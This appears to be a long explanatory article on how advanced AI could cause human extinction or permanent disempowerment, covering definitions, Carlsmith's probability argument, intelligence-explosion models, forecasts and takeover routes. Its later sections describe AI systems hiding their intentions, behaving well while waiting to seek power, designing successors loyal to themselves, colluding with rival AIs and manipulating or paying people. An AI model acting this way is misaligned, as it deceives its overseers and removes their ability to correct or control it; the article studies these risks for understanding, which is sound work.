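# How advanced AI could cause human extinction or irreversible civilisational collapse: the main scenarios and their assumptions

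## What extinction and irreversible collapse mean, and how a scenario is argued

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could kill every human being, or damage civilisation so badly that people never recover. The idea reached a wide public in 2023, when hundreds of scientists, developers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The idea remains controversial, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review covering risks from asteroids to engineered plagues, notes that many research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

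Three scenarios come up most often. In one, an AI far more capable than people takes control of the world. In another, armies give machines control of their weapons, and the machines escalate a war too quickly for anyone to stop it. In the third, automation concentrates wealth and power among so few people that most people lose their livelihood or any say in what happens next.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) defines it as AI with cognitive capacities at or above human level, while some writers reserve the term for systems that outperform people at all essential economic work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system is misaligned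 when it has goals that its makers or users did not intend. For example, if a customer-service program is built to resolve complaints but learns to hide them, it is misaligned in a small way, even if it hides them very well.

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular cause could lead to catastrophe. The term comes from computer security. Chin (2025) avoids it in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* because "threat" suggests an attacker, and some AI risks don't involve one. Chin also complains that writing on AI and extinction is mostly vague about the steps.

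### The endpoints

Human extinction is the death of every living human. Irreversible civilisational collapse leaves people alive but permanently removes their capacity for civilisation. Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive, perhaps even prosperous, but without any real influence over the future or any way to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the three because each needs its own proof, though one disaster could cause more than one. By their standard, survivors of a collapse have recovered if they rebuild enough capacity for a viable human future, even without today's institutions or machines.

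"Existential catastrophe" is the umbrella term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2013 as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord, also a philosopher, shortened this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, because extinction also destroys potential and Ord uses "humanity" to mean roughly what Bostrom means by intelligent life that began on Earth. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world that gets locked in: one without humans, one without civilisation, or one where civilisation survives in a terrible form.

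These definitions look tidy until someone applies them.

A plague that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would be worse than any disaster in recorded history, but it would not cause extinction. Michael Vermeer, who studied AI and extinction with colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that more than 800,000 people would still be alive after such a loss, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The collapse would be reversible if the survivors' descendants rebuilt, even after a thousand years, but Greaves would count it as existential if they stayed at subsistence for ever. The death toll would be the same in both cases, and nobody living through the plague could know which would follow. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery will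 never come. Anyone who calls a collapse irreversible therefore has to explain what would prevent the survivors and their descendants from ever rebuilding.

A lasting world dictatorship raises a different difficulty, because it might still be overthrown. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole world and has the technology to last, very probably, until humanity dies out, with about a 1 per cent chance that someone overthrows it. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, humanity has not lost its potential, because a free future remains possible. Greaves finds that conclusion unacceptable and prefers to work with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by how likely each is. Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 5. If freedom was secure before the takeover, the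 expected value was 100. Afterwards it is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or 5.95, a loss of about 94 per cent even though the regime might be overthrown. On this reading, "permanent" has to mean something like "very probably permanent", which is also the most that anyone could establish at the time.

The dictatorship fits Ord's third category easily but fits "permanent disempowerment" less well, because humanity as a whole has lost its influence while a few humans have more power than anyone ever had. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify how widely people must share influence for humanity to count as having any. The answer matters for the inequality scenario, in which a small class of owners might stay in charge of the machines.

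The most disputed case is one in which people live comfortably but have no say in humanity's future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this relative disempowerment. People keep or gain wealth through shares, state redistribution or a basic income, but AI systems make more and more of the economy's decisions, until almost all of its activity serves ends that have nothing to do with people. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential.

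*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) summarises work by the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment imposed on us by AI systems outside our control, but he does not assume that humans should always keep power. Greaves goes further and allows that even the replacement of humans by other intelligent, sentient beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Whether a comfortable life without power should be classed with extinction therefore depends on how much self-government is worth, which evidence about AI will not settle.

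### The chain from cause to final outcome

An author who argues that AI could cause extinction or irreversible collapse has to show how some first cause could lead to that outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the sequence for disasters: a hazard involving AI has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then survival or recovery fails.

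An invented example shows how much each step requires. The cause is a fault in software that balances electricity grids. The fault spreads if telephones, transport and hospitals fail along with the power. Intervention fails if engineers cannot isolate the problem, perhaps because the repair crews depend on the same telephones. The failure becomes a catastrophe if it lasts so long, in so many countries, that food supplies and governments break down. The collapse is irreversible only if the survivors can never rebuild.

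Real cases need not follow this order. Several steps can happen at once, and extinction could come during the catastrophe, with no separate stage of failed recovery. Gradual disempowerment follows a different chain, which involves no disaster. People hand consequential decisions to AI, lose the practical ability to challenge or revise the arrangement, and eventually have no realistic way back.

The bookkeeping can go into one line. Write C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, E for any of the three endpoints, and Q for the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then:

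P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent and Q were 95 per cent (again, invented figures), the first term would be 0.5 per cent. The second term covers the slow routes, and leaving it out means assuming that they cannot happen. Sienicki and Sienicki offer the formula as a way to account for the risk and put no numbers in it. They point out that Q could fall even as the total risk went down, if better safeguards mainly prevented the milder, more recoverable disasters and the remaining ones were worse.

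The formula also shows why evidence for one link is not evidence for the rest. An experiment in which an AI system deceives its testers is evidence about the cause, and perhaps about whether intervention would fail, but not about whether the survivors of a catastrophe could farm. Sienicki and Sienicki cite mathematical models of linked networks, which show that failures can cascade between systems that would be sturdier apart. These models support only the step about spread, and only where real infrastructure resembles them. A well-documented first step can make the later ones seem better supported than they are. People also make the opposite mistake of concluding that breaking one link prevents the outcome, when it blocks only one pathway and another may lead to the same endpoint.

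A conditional argument also differs from a forecast. "If an AI had goals that conflicted with ours, and the means to overpower everyone, it would probably do so" is conditional, and could be sound even if nobody ever builds such a system. A forecast must also estimate how likely the conditions are, and the published probability figures are attempts to do this. Sienicki and Sienicki do not assume that AGI will arrive or that it must seek power. Vermeer's team at RAND asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

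A scenario that includes dates can look like a forecast. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell five such stories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. In one, humanoid robots become common from 2027 and join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They offer the stories as possibilities to avoid, in answer to people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. A missed date would not refute the mechanism a story describes, and vivid detail does not make the story more probable.

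### The three scenarios

The takeover scenario is the most discussed. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, breaks it into three claims. First, people build AI systems that have goals and outperform humans at many valuable tasks, including strategy. Second, this superiority lets the systems take control of the future, either through a sudden plan or by slowly accumulating social and economic power. Third, the systems' goals differ from what humans want. AI Impacts finds the main argument for this scenario suggestive, "though not watertight", and adds that a claim as extreme as the destruction of everything carries a heavy burden of proof.

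The war scenario does not require misaligned AI, because every system does what its owners told it to do. Critch and Tsimerman describe states that hand control of millions of drones to AI because people cannot coordinate them quickly enough. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations tighten their "red lines" and write them into the drones' instructions. When one side crosses a line, the other side's fleet attacks automatically, the counterattack crosses a more serious line, and the fighting escalates. A leader who tries to stop it struggles to do so and looks weak at home. In the scenario, the war kills almost everyone. That last step needs the most support, since even terrible wars have always left survivors.

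The inequality scenario starts from the fact that economies currently need people. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of US national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that money goes to whoever owns the AI, and political influence may follow. In the mildest version, people end up living on an allowance with no political say. In the harshest, described by Critch and Tsimerman, robots become the main producers and consumers, solar panels earn more than crops on the same land, and people starve because they can no longer compete for food. Nobody plans this, and the process is slow enough to give governments and voters years to act, so the scenario depends mainly on the assumption that they fail to stop it.

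Most authors expect the AI in the takeover scenario to harm people as a by-product of pursuing other goals, not out of hatred, so "hostile", the word popular accounts often use, fits it only loosely. The AI's goals and means matter more than its attitude towards people. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a misaligned system that treats human oversight as an obstacle and remakes the environment on a huge scale, killing people because it is indifferent to their survival. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither consciousness nor ill will is necessary. Even in the one story where Critch and Tsimerman give the AI an intent to kill, the machines harvest living things, including humans, for building material and fuel.

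### Other ways of dividing the field

Critch and Tsimerman classify scenarios of "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, first by whether anyone meant to kill. If someone did, they classify the scenario by whether the intent lay with a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. They apply the legal idea of transferred intent, so a war meant to destroy one enemy counts as intentional even if it happens to destroy everyone. Their unintentional case is the inequality story. States hold the intent in the drone war, and AI holds it in the takeover story. The other two stories concern a robotics company that releases a pathogen during a conflict with governments, and small groups that rehearse mass murder in simulated worlds.

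The scheme covers all killings but nothing else. It leaves out a future in which humanity is comfortable but powerless, as well as extinction through falling birth rates, which the two authors deliberately exclude. The phrase "almost all" also blurs the earlier distinction, because the plague with 800,000 survivors would count as an omnicide but not as an extinction.

A group of doctors and public health experts came closer to the three scenarios in a 2023 paper in BMJ Global Health. *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, by McCoy, Federspiel and colleagues, lists three dangers from the misuse of narrow AI, meaning AI built for a limited range of tasks: the control and manipulation of people, deadlier and more dehumanised weapons, and the obsolescence of human labour. It then adds a fourth danger, self-improving AGI. The paper's summary describes the first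 three as threats to health and applies the word "existential" only to AGI, so anyone who argues that autonomous weapons or automation could end humanity is claiming more than the paper does.

Companies tend to use a simpler split between misuse, where people do harm with AI, and loss of control, where the AI escapes human control. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, bases its safety framework on these two categories and defines the second as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the company down for not breaking loss of control into anything more specific. The criticism is fair, because two of the three scenarios fit neither category well. Drones that follow orders into a world war are still under human control, and a firm that replaces its staff with software is not really misusing it.

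Many authors therefore add a third heading, structural risk, for harm that arises from how many people and systems interact. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's contrast between decisive and accumulative risk serves a similar purpose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) instead broadens the term "loss of control" to include cases where humans lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI has disrupted the systems through which they exercised it.

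## Could AI become powerful enough to take control from humanity?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is the usual starting point for the takeover scenario. In it, Joe Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a rough probability, conditional on the earlier ones being true. He set the deadline at 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live until then.

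The AI systems he has in mind outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand reasonably accurately what they could do if they gained power over people. A system could meet all three conditions without being a superintelligence.

The short labels below come from the philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The last column gives the overall result if the premise in that row were certain and the other five kept Carlsmith's figures.

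| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Overall result if certain |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: such systems become feasible and affordable to build | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Power-seeking: some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
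| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The six figures multiply to 5.1 per cent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. He would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't quite fit the premises.

The two premises at 40 per cent, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, could change the total most. Raising both to 80 per cent and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives 20.6 per cent, while lowering only disempowerment to 20 per cent gives 2.6 per cent. Carlsmith's low and high guesses produced totals of about 1 and 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent without changing the original six figures.

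His reasons for doubt are more informative than his numbers. The incentives might be weak if collections of narrow, specialised programs can do most of the work. Companies and governments would probably have to mishandle many smaller accidents before the damage reached $1 trillion. Even that is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less serious than humanity losing control of the world.

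Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so an argument looks weaker the more steps it is divided into. Six steps at 80 per cent each give a total of 26 per cent. If someone splits each step in two and gives each half a cautious 80 per cent, the total drops to 7 per cent for the same scenario.

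Readers also tend to forget what they have already assumed. By the fifth premise, they should be picturing a world where AI has done a trillion dollars of damage despite plenty of warning. Institutions in that world are probably worse than average at controlling AI, so readers who imagine competent ones will underestimate the fifth premise's probability. Humanity could also lose power by a route that skips one of the premises. Carlsmith accepts all of this, but replies that a single overall guess can hide just as many steps, and that some outcomes really do need several things to go wrong. He also recast the argument as three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This match is weak support because he deliberately kept his figures consistent. The product seems more useful for helping two people find where they disagree than as a measurement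 of the risk.

Alignment difficulty and power-seeking depend on what an AI system would want. Possibility and disempowerment depend on what it could do.

### Room above the human level

Machines need not share the physical limits of the human brain, which has to fit inside a skull, runs on about 20 watts, and has neurons that fire a few hundred times a second at most. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster, according to *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to the best of them in about a year. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days.

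Unlike running a country or testing a drug, Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself millions of times. The speed of progress in Go is therefore weak evidence about speed elsewhere. But MIRI's main point, that progress has no special reason to stop at the human level, seems right.

Greater intelligence does not automatically bring control. Writers on AI risk often point out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight", since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never had control over the fate of mice. People will also shape the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

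### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could build an even better one, with each improvement speeding up the next. Good called this process an intelligence explosion.

The best-known careful statement of the idea is the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. Suppose people build an AI as intelligent as they are, using a method they can extend, for instance with more computing power or better training. Extending the method produces an AI somewhat more intelligent than any human. That AI is better than humans at designing AI, so it can produce a still more intelligent one, and enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first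 step and decades for each later one. He also made exceptions for "defeaters", such as a war, a ban or lack of interest.

The argument that AI could improve itself far beyond human intelligence depends mostly on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If the thesis is false, self-improvement could level off. For example, people might build an AI 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, which improves on itself by only 5 per cent, and its successor by only 2.5 per cent. If the gains keep halving, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above the human starting point, however long the process continues.

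Economists approach the same question through returns to research. Imagine that AI does all the research on AI, so that doubling the AI's capability also doubles the research effort. Let r be the number of times capability doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. In the simplest version of this model, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Starting from a first doubling that takes 12 months:

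| r | First four doubling times, in months | Total time if the pattern never stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12, 34, 96, 272 | No limit |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | About 9 years |
| 3.6 | 12, 7.3, 4.4, 2.7 | About 2.5 years |
| No diminishing returns | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 2 years |

If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve, so progress slows down. If r is above 1, progress speeds up. In the last row, each doubling takes as much work as the one before but half the time, so any number of doublings fits inside two years. The 12 months for the first doubling is arbitrary, and halving it would halve all the totals.

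*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, as shown in the table. That range covers everything from progress that peters out to runaway growth, so the paper gives only about a 50 per cent chance that better software alone would make progress accelerate. The chance rises to about 75 per cent if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90 per cent if robots build the chip factories too. All three estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

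Each cycle of these feedback loops takes time. Training a leading model takes about three months, producing a large stock of new chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years. Davidson and colleagues therefore think a leap to superintelligence within hours or days, which Bostrom discussed in 2014, is very unlikely. But they think progress could go a long way before it reached physical limits. They roughly estimate that software could become a trillion times more efficient, which they equate to about four jumps the size of the one from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to its successor, GPT-4.

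Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that models of this kind make runaway growth look too easy. They treat improvement as continuous, but each system has to be built before it can work on the next. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. He proves that capability can grow towards infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time never falls below, say, three months, this can't happen, however large each improvement is.

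With that floor, the last row of the table becomes 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 and so on. Capability still grows 16-fold in the first two years and 16-fold every year after that, but the growth stops accelerating. Ord expects a similar pattern, in which growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles at a fast, steady rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and eventually flattens. He doesn't present this as reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress.

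The strongest opposition comes from Thorstad, in a separate 2025 paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list it among what may be the best arguments against an intelligence explosion, though they worry about one themselves. Thorstad thinks that such a dramatic claim needs far better evidence than its defenders have given. Good ideas get harder to find, and by one well-known estimate it now takes 18 times as many researchers to double the density of computer chips as in the early 1970s. A single slow stage can hold up a whole research process, and physical limits will eventually stop any growth. Huge increases in computing power have also often produced only modest gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, improved roughly linearly while their hardware improved exponentially.

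Some of these objections have good answers. The model above already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and its result depends on whether the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip research has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of all inputs, although they expect a lower figure for researchers' thinking alone. As for chess, Ord points out that the usual rating scale is logarithmic, and that the same record shows exponential growth when ratings are converted to the odds of beating a fixed opponent. But this reply is also a problem for people who expect AI to become "ten times more intelligent", because it leaves that phrase with no obvious meaning.

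Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss, because experiments need computers as well as ideas. If the workforce doubles but the number of computers doesn't, researchers will spend a lot of time waiting to run experiments. Ord shows that growth over a limited early period neither confirms nor rules out an intelligence explosion, because the outcome depends on how returns behave later.

AI researchers are split on whether AI that did nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the typical respondent gave this argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, as in earlier surveys going back to 2016.

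### AI research in late 2026

Until recently, this debate had little direct evidence. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team examined performance data, computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance.

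The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to measure and perhaps the easiest to speed up. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check all of the reasoning.

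Even taken at face value, the finding shows only that AI can make AI research faster, not that each further gain will come sooner than the last, as in an intelligence explosion. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

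In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### When it might arrive

The AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The group later explained that it considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that its median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures with events and found that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to 75 per cent. In August 2026, *Q2.5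 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had hardly moved.

Three months later, they had moved their forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, whose previous forecast was the earliest in the group, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

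The group calls METR's report the biggest single reason for the change. They calculated from it that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, a speed-up they had given less than a 4 per cent chance in their most aggressive model. The forecast is therefore sensitive to one uncertain measurement, and much of the case for 2027 weakens if METR's lower figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth.

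AI researchers as a group had expected a much longer wait. The 2,778 who answered Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave a 50 per cent chance of AI outperforming people at every task by 2047, and a 10 per cent chance by 2027. Ord gave a less precise estimate, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*.

Different definitions explain some of the gap, since a machine that can replace AI researchers might not be able to replace lawyers. They can't explain all of it, because the AI Futures Project's later milestone is defined much like the survey's and the dates are still about 20 years apart. The survey is also three years older than METR's finding, and nobody knows how much the same researchers would have changed their forecasts since then.

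Carlsmith's argument depends less on the exact year advanced AI becomes possible than on whether it does so by 2070. All the median dates fall well before then, and a reader who therefore raises the probability of this premise from 65 to 95 per cent gets a total of 7.5 per cent instead of 5.1. Early dates may raise the total more through the later premises, because people who have months to notice and correct a problem will probably do worse than people who have decades.

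### From capability to control

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate the world against all opposition. Fast progress could turn a short head start into such an advantage. If capability doubles every year, a developer who is six months ahead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same head start makes the developer's system 64 times as capable.

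Davidson and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion driven purely by software to concentrate power the most, perhaps in a single company, because whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms would need nobody else. An explosion that required new chips would give leverage to countries in the supply chain, such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. One that also required new factories would spread power even more widely.

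But a 64-fold lead on some measure of capability does not necessarily make its holder 64 times as powerful. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about whether superintelligence could neutralise another country's nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that defenders could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. Carlsmith adds that an AI could outperform the best individual in every field and still lose to large organisations, which will have advanced technology and AI systems of their own.

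He also doubts that a takeover requires a single dominant AI. No one person or government rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no power in it. Humans could likewise lose control completely to many AI systems that have different goals and compete and bargain with each other.

Copying would give AI an advantage that no human group has. A company that trains one capable system can run many copies of it at once, and the copies may share information and coordinate far better than people do. But each copy needs computing power, which is expensive and hard to hide when acquired on a large scale. Copies or subordinate systems also might not stay loyal. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) cites economist Joshua Gans's argument that an AI might hold back from seizing everything because it could not control the other AIs whose help it would need.

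An AI system without a body could still act through people. It might pay, persuade or threaten them, or make them promises, and many would not need to know whom they were working for. Carlsmith counts all of these as possible sources of power, but how much an AI could achieve with them is uncertain. Keeping thousands of people cooperating while police forces, banks and other AI systems look for signs of trouble would probably be harder than persuading one employee.

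The hardest obstacle to an AI takeover is AI's dependence on physical infrastructure that people run. AI needs chips from factories that cost billions of dollars and electricity from grids that people maintain. If an AI turned on humanity before it could replace those workers, it would lose its supply of both. A lasting takeover therefore requires either human cooperation or enough robots to replace human workers. This obstacle shrinks as people automate factories and power stations for ordinary commercial reasons.

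Thompson, an economist, argues that this dependence is grounds for optimism. He grants that the superintelligence cares nothing for people and is far stronger than they are. If several such systems compete, people can move away from the greediest, which gives each a reason to moderate its demands. If there is only one and people can't escape it, it still does better, if it is patient, by taking part of what they produce every year than by ruining them once. If it has no long-term stake in them, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays in advance. On this account, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, can't leave, and face an AI that cares only about the short term.

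This reasoning holds only if humans make something that the AI can't get more cheaply without them. Once robots can mine, build and repair at lower cost, people lose the leverage they had from threatening to stop work, and the land and energy they use may be worth more than what they produce. The ruler Thompson describes would keep people alive as subjects with no prospect of removing it, which is permanent disempowerment. Even if he is right that humanity would survive, an AI could still take control.

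Rival AIs could check one another more directly if some of them remained under human control and helped to detect or resist the rest. Carlsmith expects defences of this kind to exist. They could fail if making a system safe also makes it slower or less capable, because careful developers would then be defending themselves with weaker tools. They could also fail if developers use the same training methods, which could produce the same faults everywhere. And rivalry among AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will side with people, since two systems with different goals might expect to lose less by making a deal with each other than by fighting.

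### Sudden and slow takeovers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, defend the bleakest version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe how a takeover might happen but don't present the details as a prediction. They compare it to a game against a top chess program, which anyone can predict will win even though nobody can predict its moves. They argue that a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was confident of success, so the first clear warning would come too late to use, and humanity would have to solve the problem on the first attempt.

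If an AI were as much better than people at everything relevant as chess engines are at chess, it would be hard to deny that it could take control. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people start with the factories, armies and power stations, and an AI would have to acquire them without attracting attention. Carlsmith also warns against confusing "better than human" with "able to do anything", which are very different levels of ability.

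In the darker of the two endings to *AI 2027*, people give the AI most of what it needs to take control. A fictional American company finds evidence that its most advanced system is working against it, but keeps using the system because it fears losing its lead to China. The system designs a successor that is loyal to itself. The successor is so useful that the company and the government give it more and more authority. It later makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which the public mistakes for a peace settlement. Robots and factories multiply, and the machines turn on humanity only in 2030, when they no longer need human workers.

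This story avoids the physical obstacle because people build and welcome the robots themselves. It also lasts long enough for people to have several chances to stop, so it depends on those in charge repeatedly making the same mistake. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a second ending, from roughly the same premises, in which the company slows down.

Carlsmith thinks people might well correct course after early AI failures. Some countries cut back on nuclear power after serious accidents, and most of the world has avoided human cloning. He can imagine AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, people containing the damage, and governments responding with bans that would look extreme today. He can also imagine a system with long-term aims behaving well for years after its release because openly seeking power is not yet worth the risk. Its good record could therefore indicate that it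 is waiting as much as that it is safe.

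## Why a superintelligence might act against human interests

An AI would have a reason to wait like that only if it wanted something that people would try to prevent. Carlsmith's estimates imply a combined probability of 26 per cent for his two premises about this, alignment difficulty and power-seeking, assuming that people can build such systems and want to. The argument behind these premises is that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, that training might well give it the wrong one, and that many wrong goals would give it a reason to take power.

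A goal here is an outcome that a system reliably works towards. A chess program has the goal of winning because it picks moves that lead to a win, whatever its opponent does.

### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could excel at all three while its only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi or count the grains of sand on an island.

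Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom also thought that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human values, but that is a separate claim about engineering.

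Many people find the thesis hard to believe because they expect a machine that outthinks us in physics and strategy to outthink us in ethics too, and to notice that turning the world into paperclips is pointless. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say its proponents predict a machine with general intelligence, but then assume that it has only a narrower skill at reaching whatever goal it starts with. In their view, people can ask whether their goals make sense, so a more intelligent machine should be able to as well. The philosopher Peter Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as a sign that learning about the world and learning about right and wrong depend on each other. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very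 few of the twentieth century's great scientists became supporters of the Nazis.

In the full paper, Dung replies that understanding morality doesn't make anyone care about it. An AI might answer moral questions better than any philosopher and have no wish to act on the answers. An AI that wants only paperclips could reconsider that goal, but it has no motive to change it, because it would then make fewer paperclips. People sometimes change their deepest goals, but Dung answers that they don't give up basic drives such as the need for air, and that an AI's goals might be equally basic. Häggström (2021) also defends the argument against Müller and Cannon's objections in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

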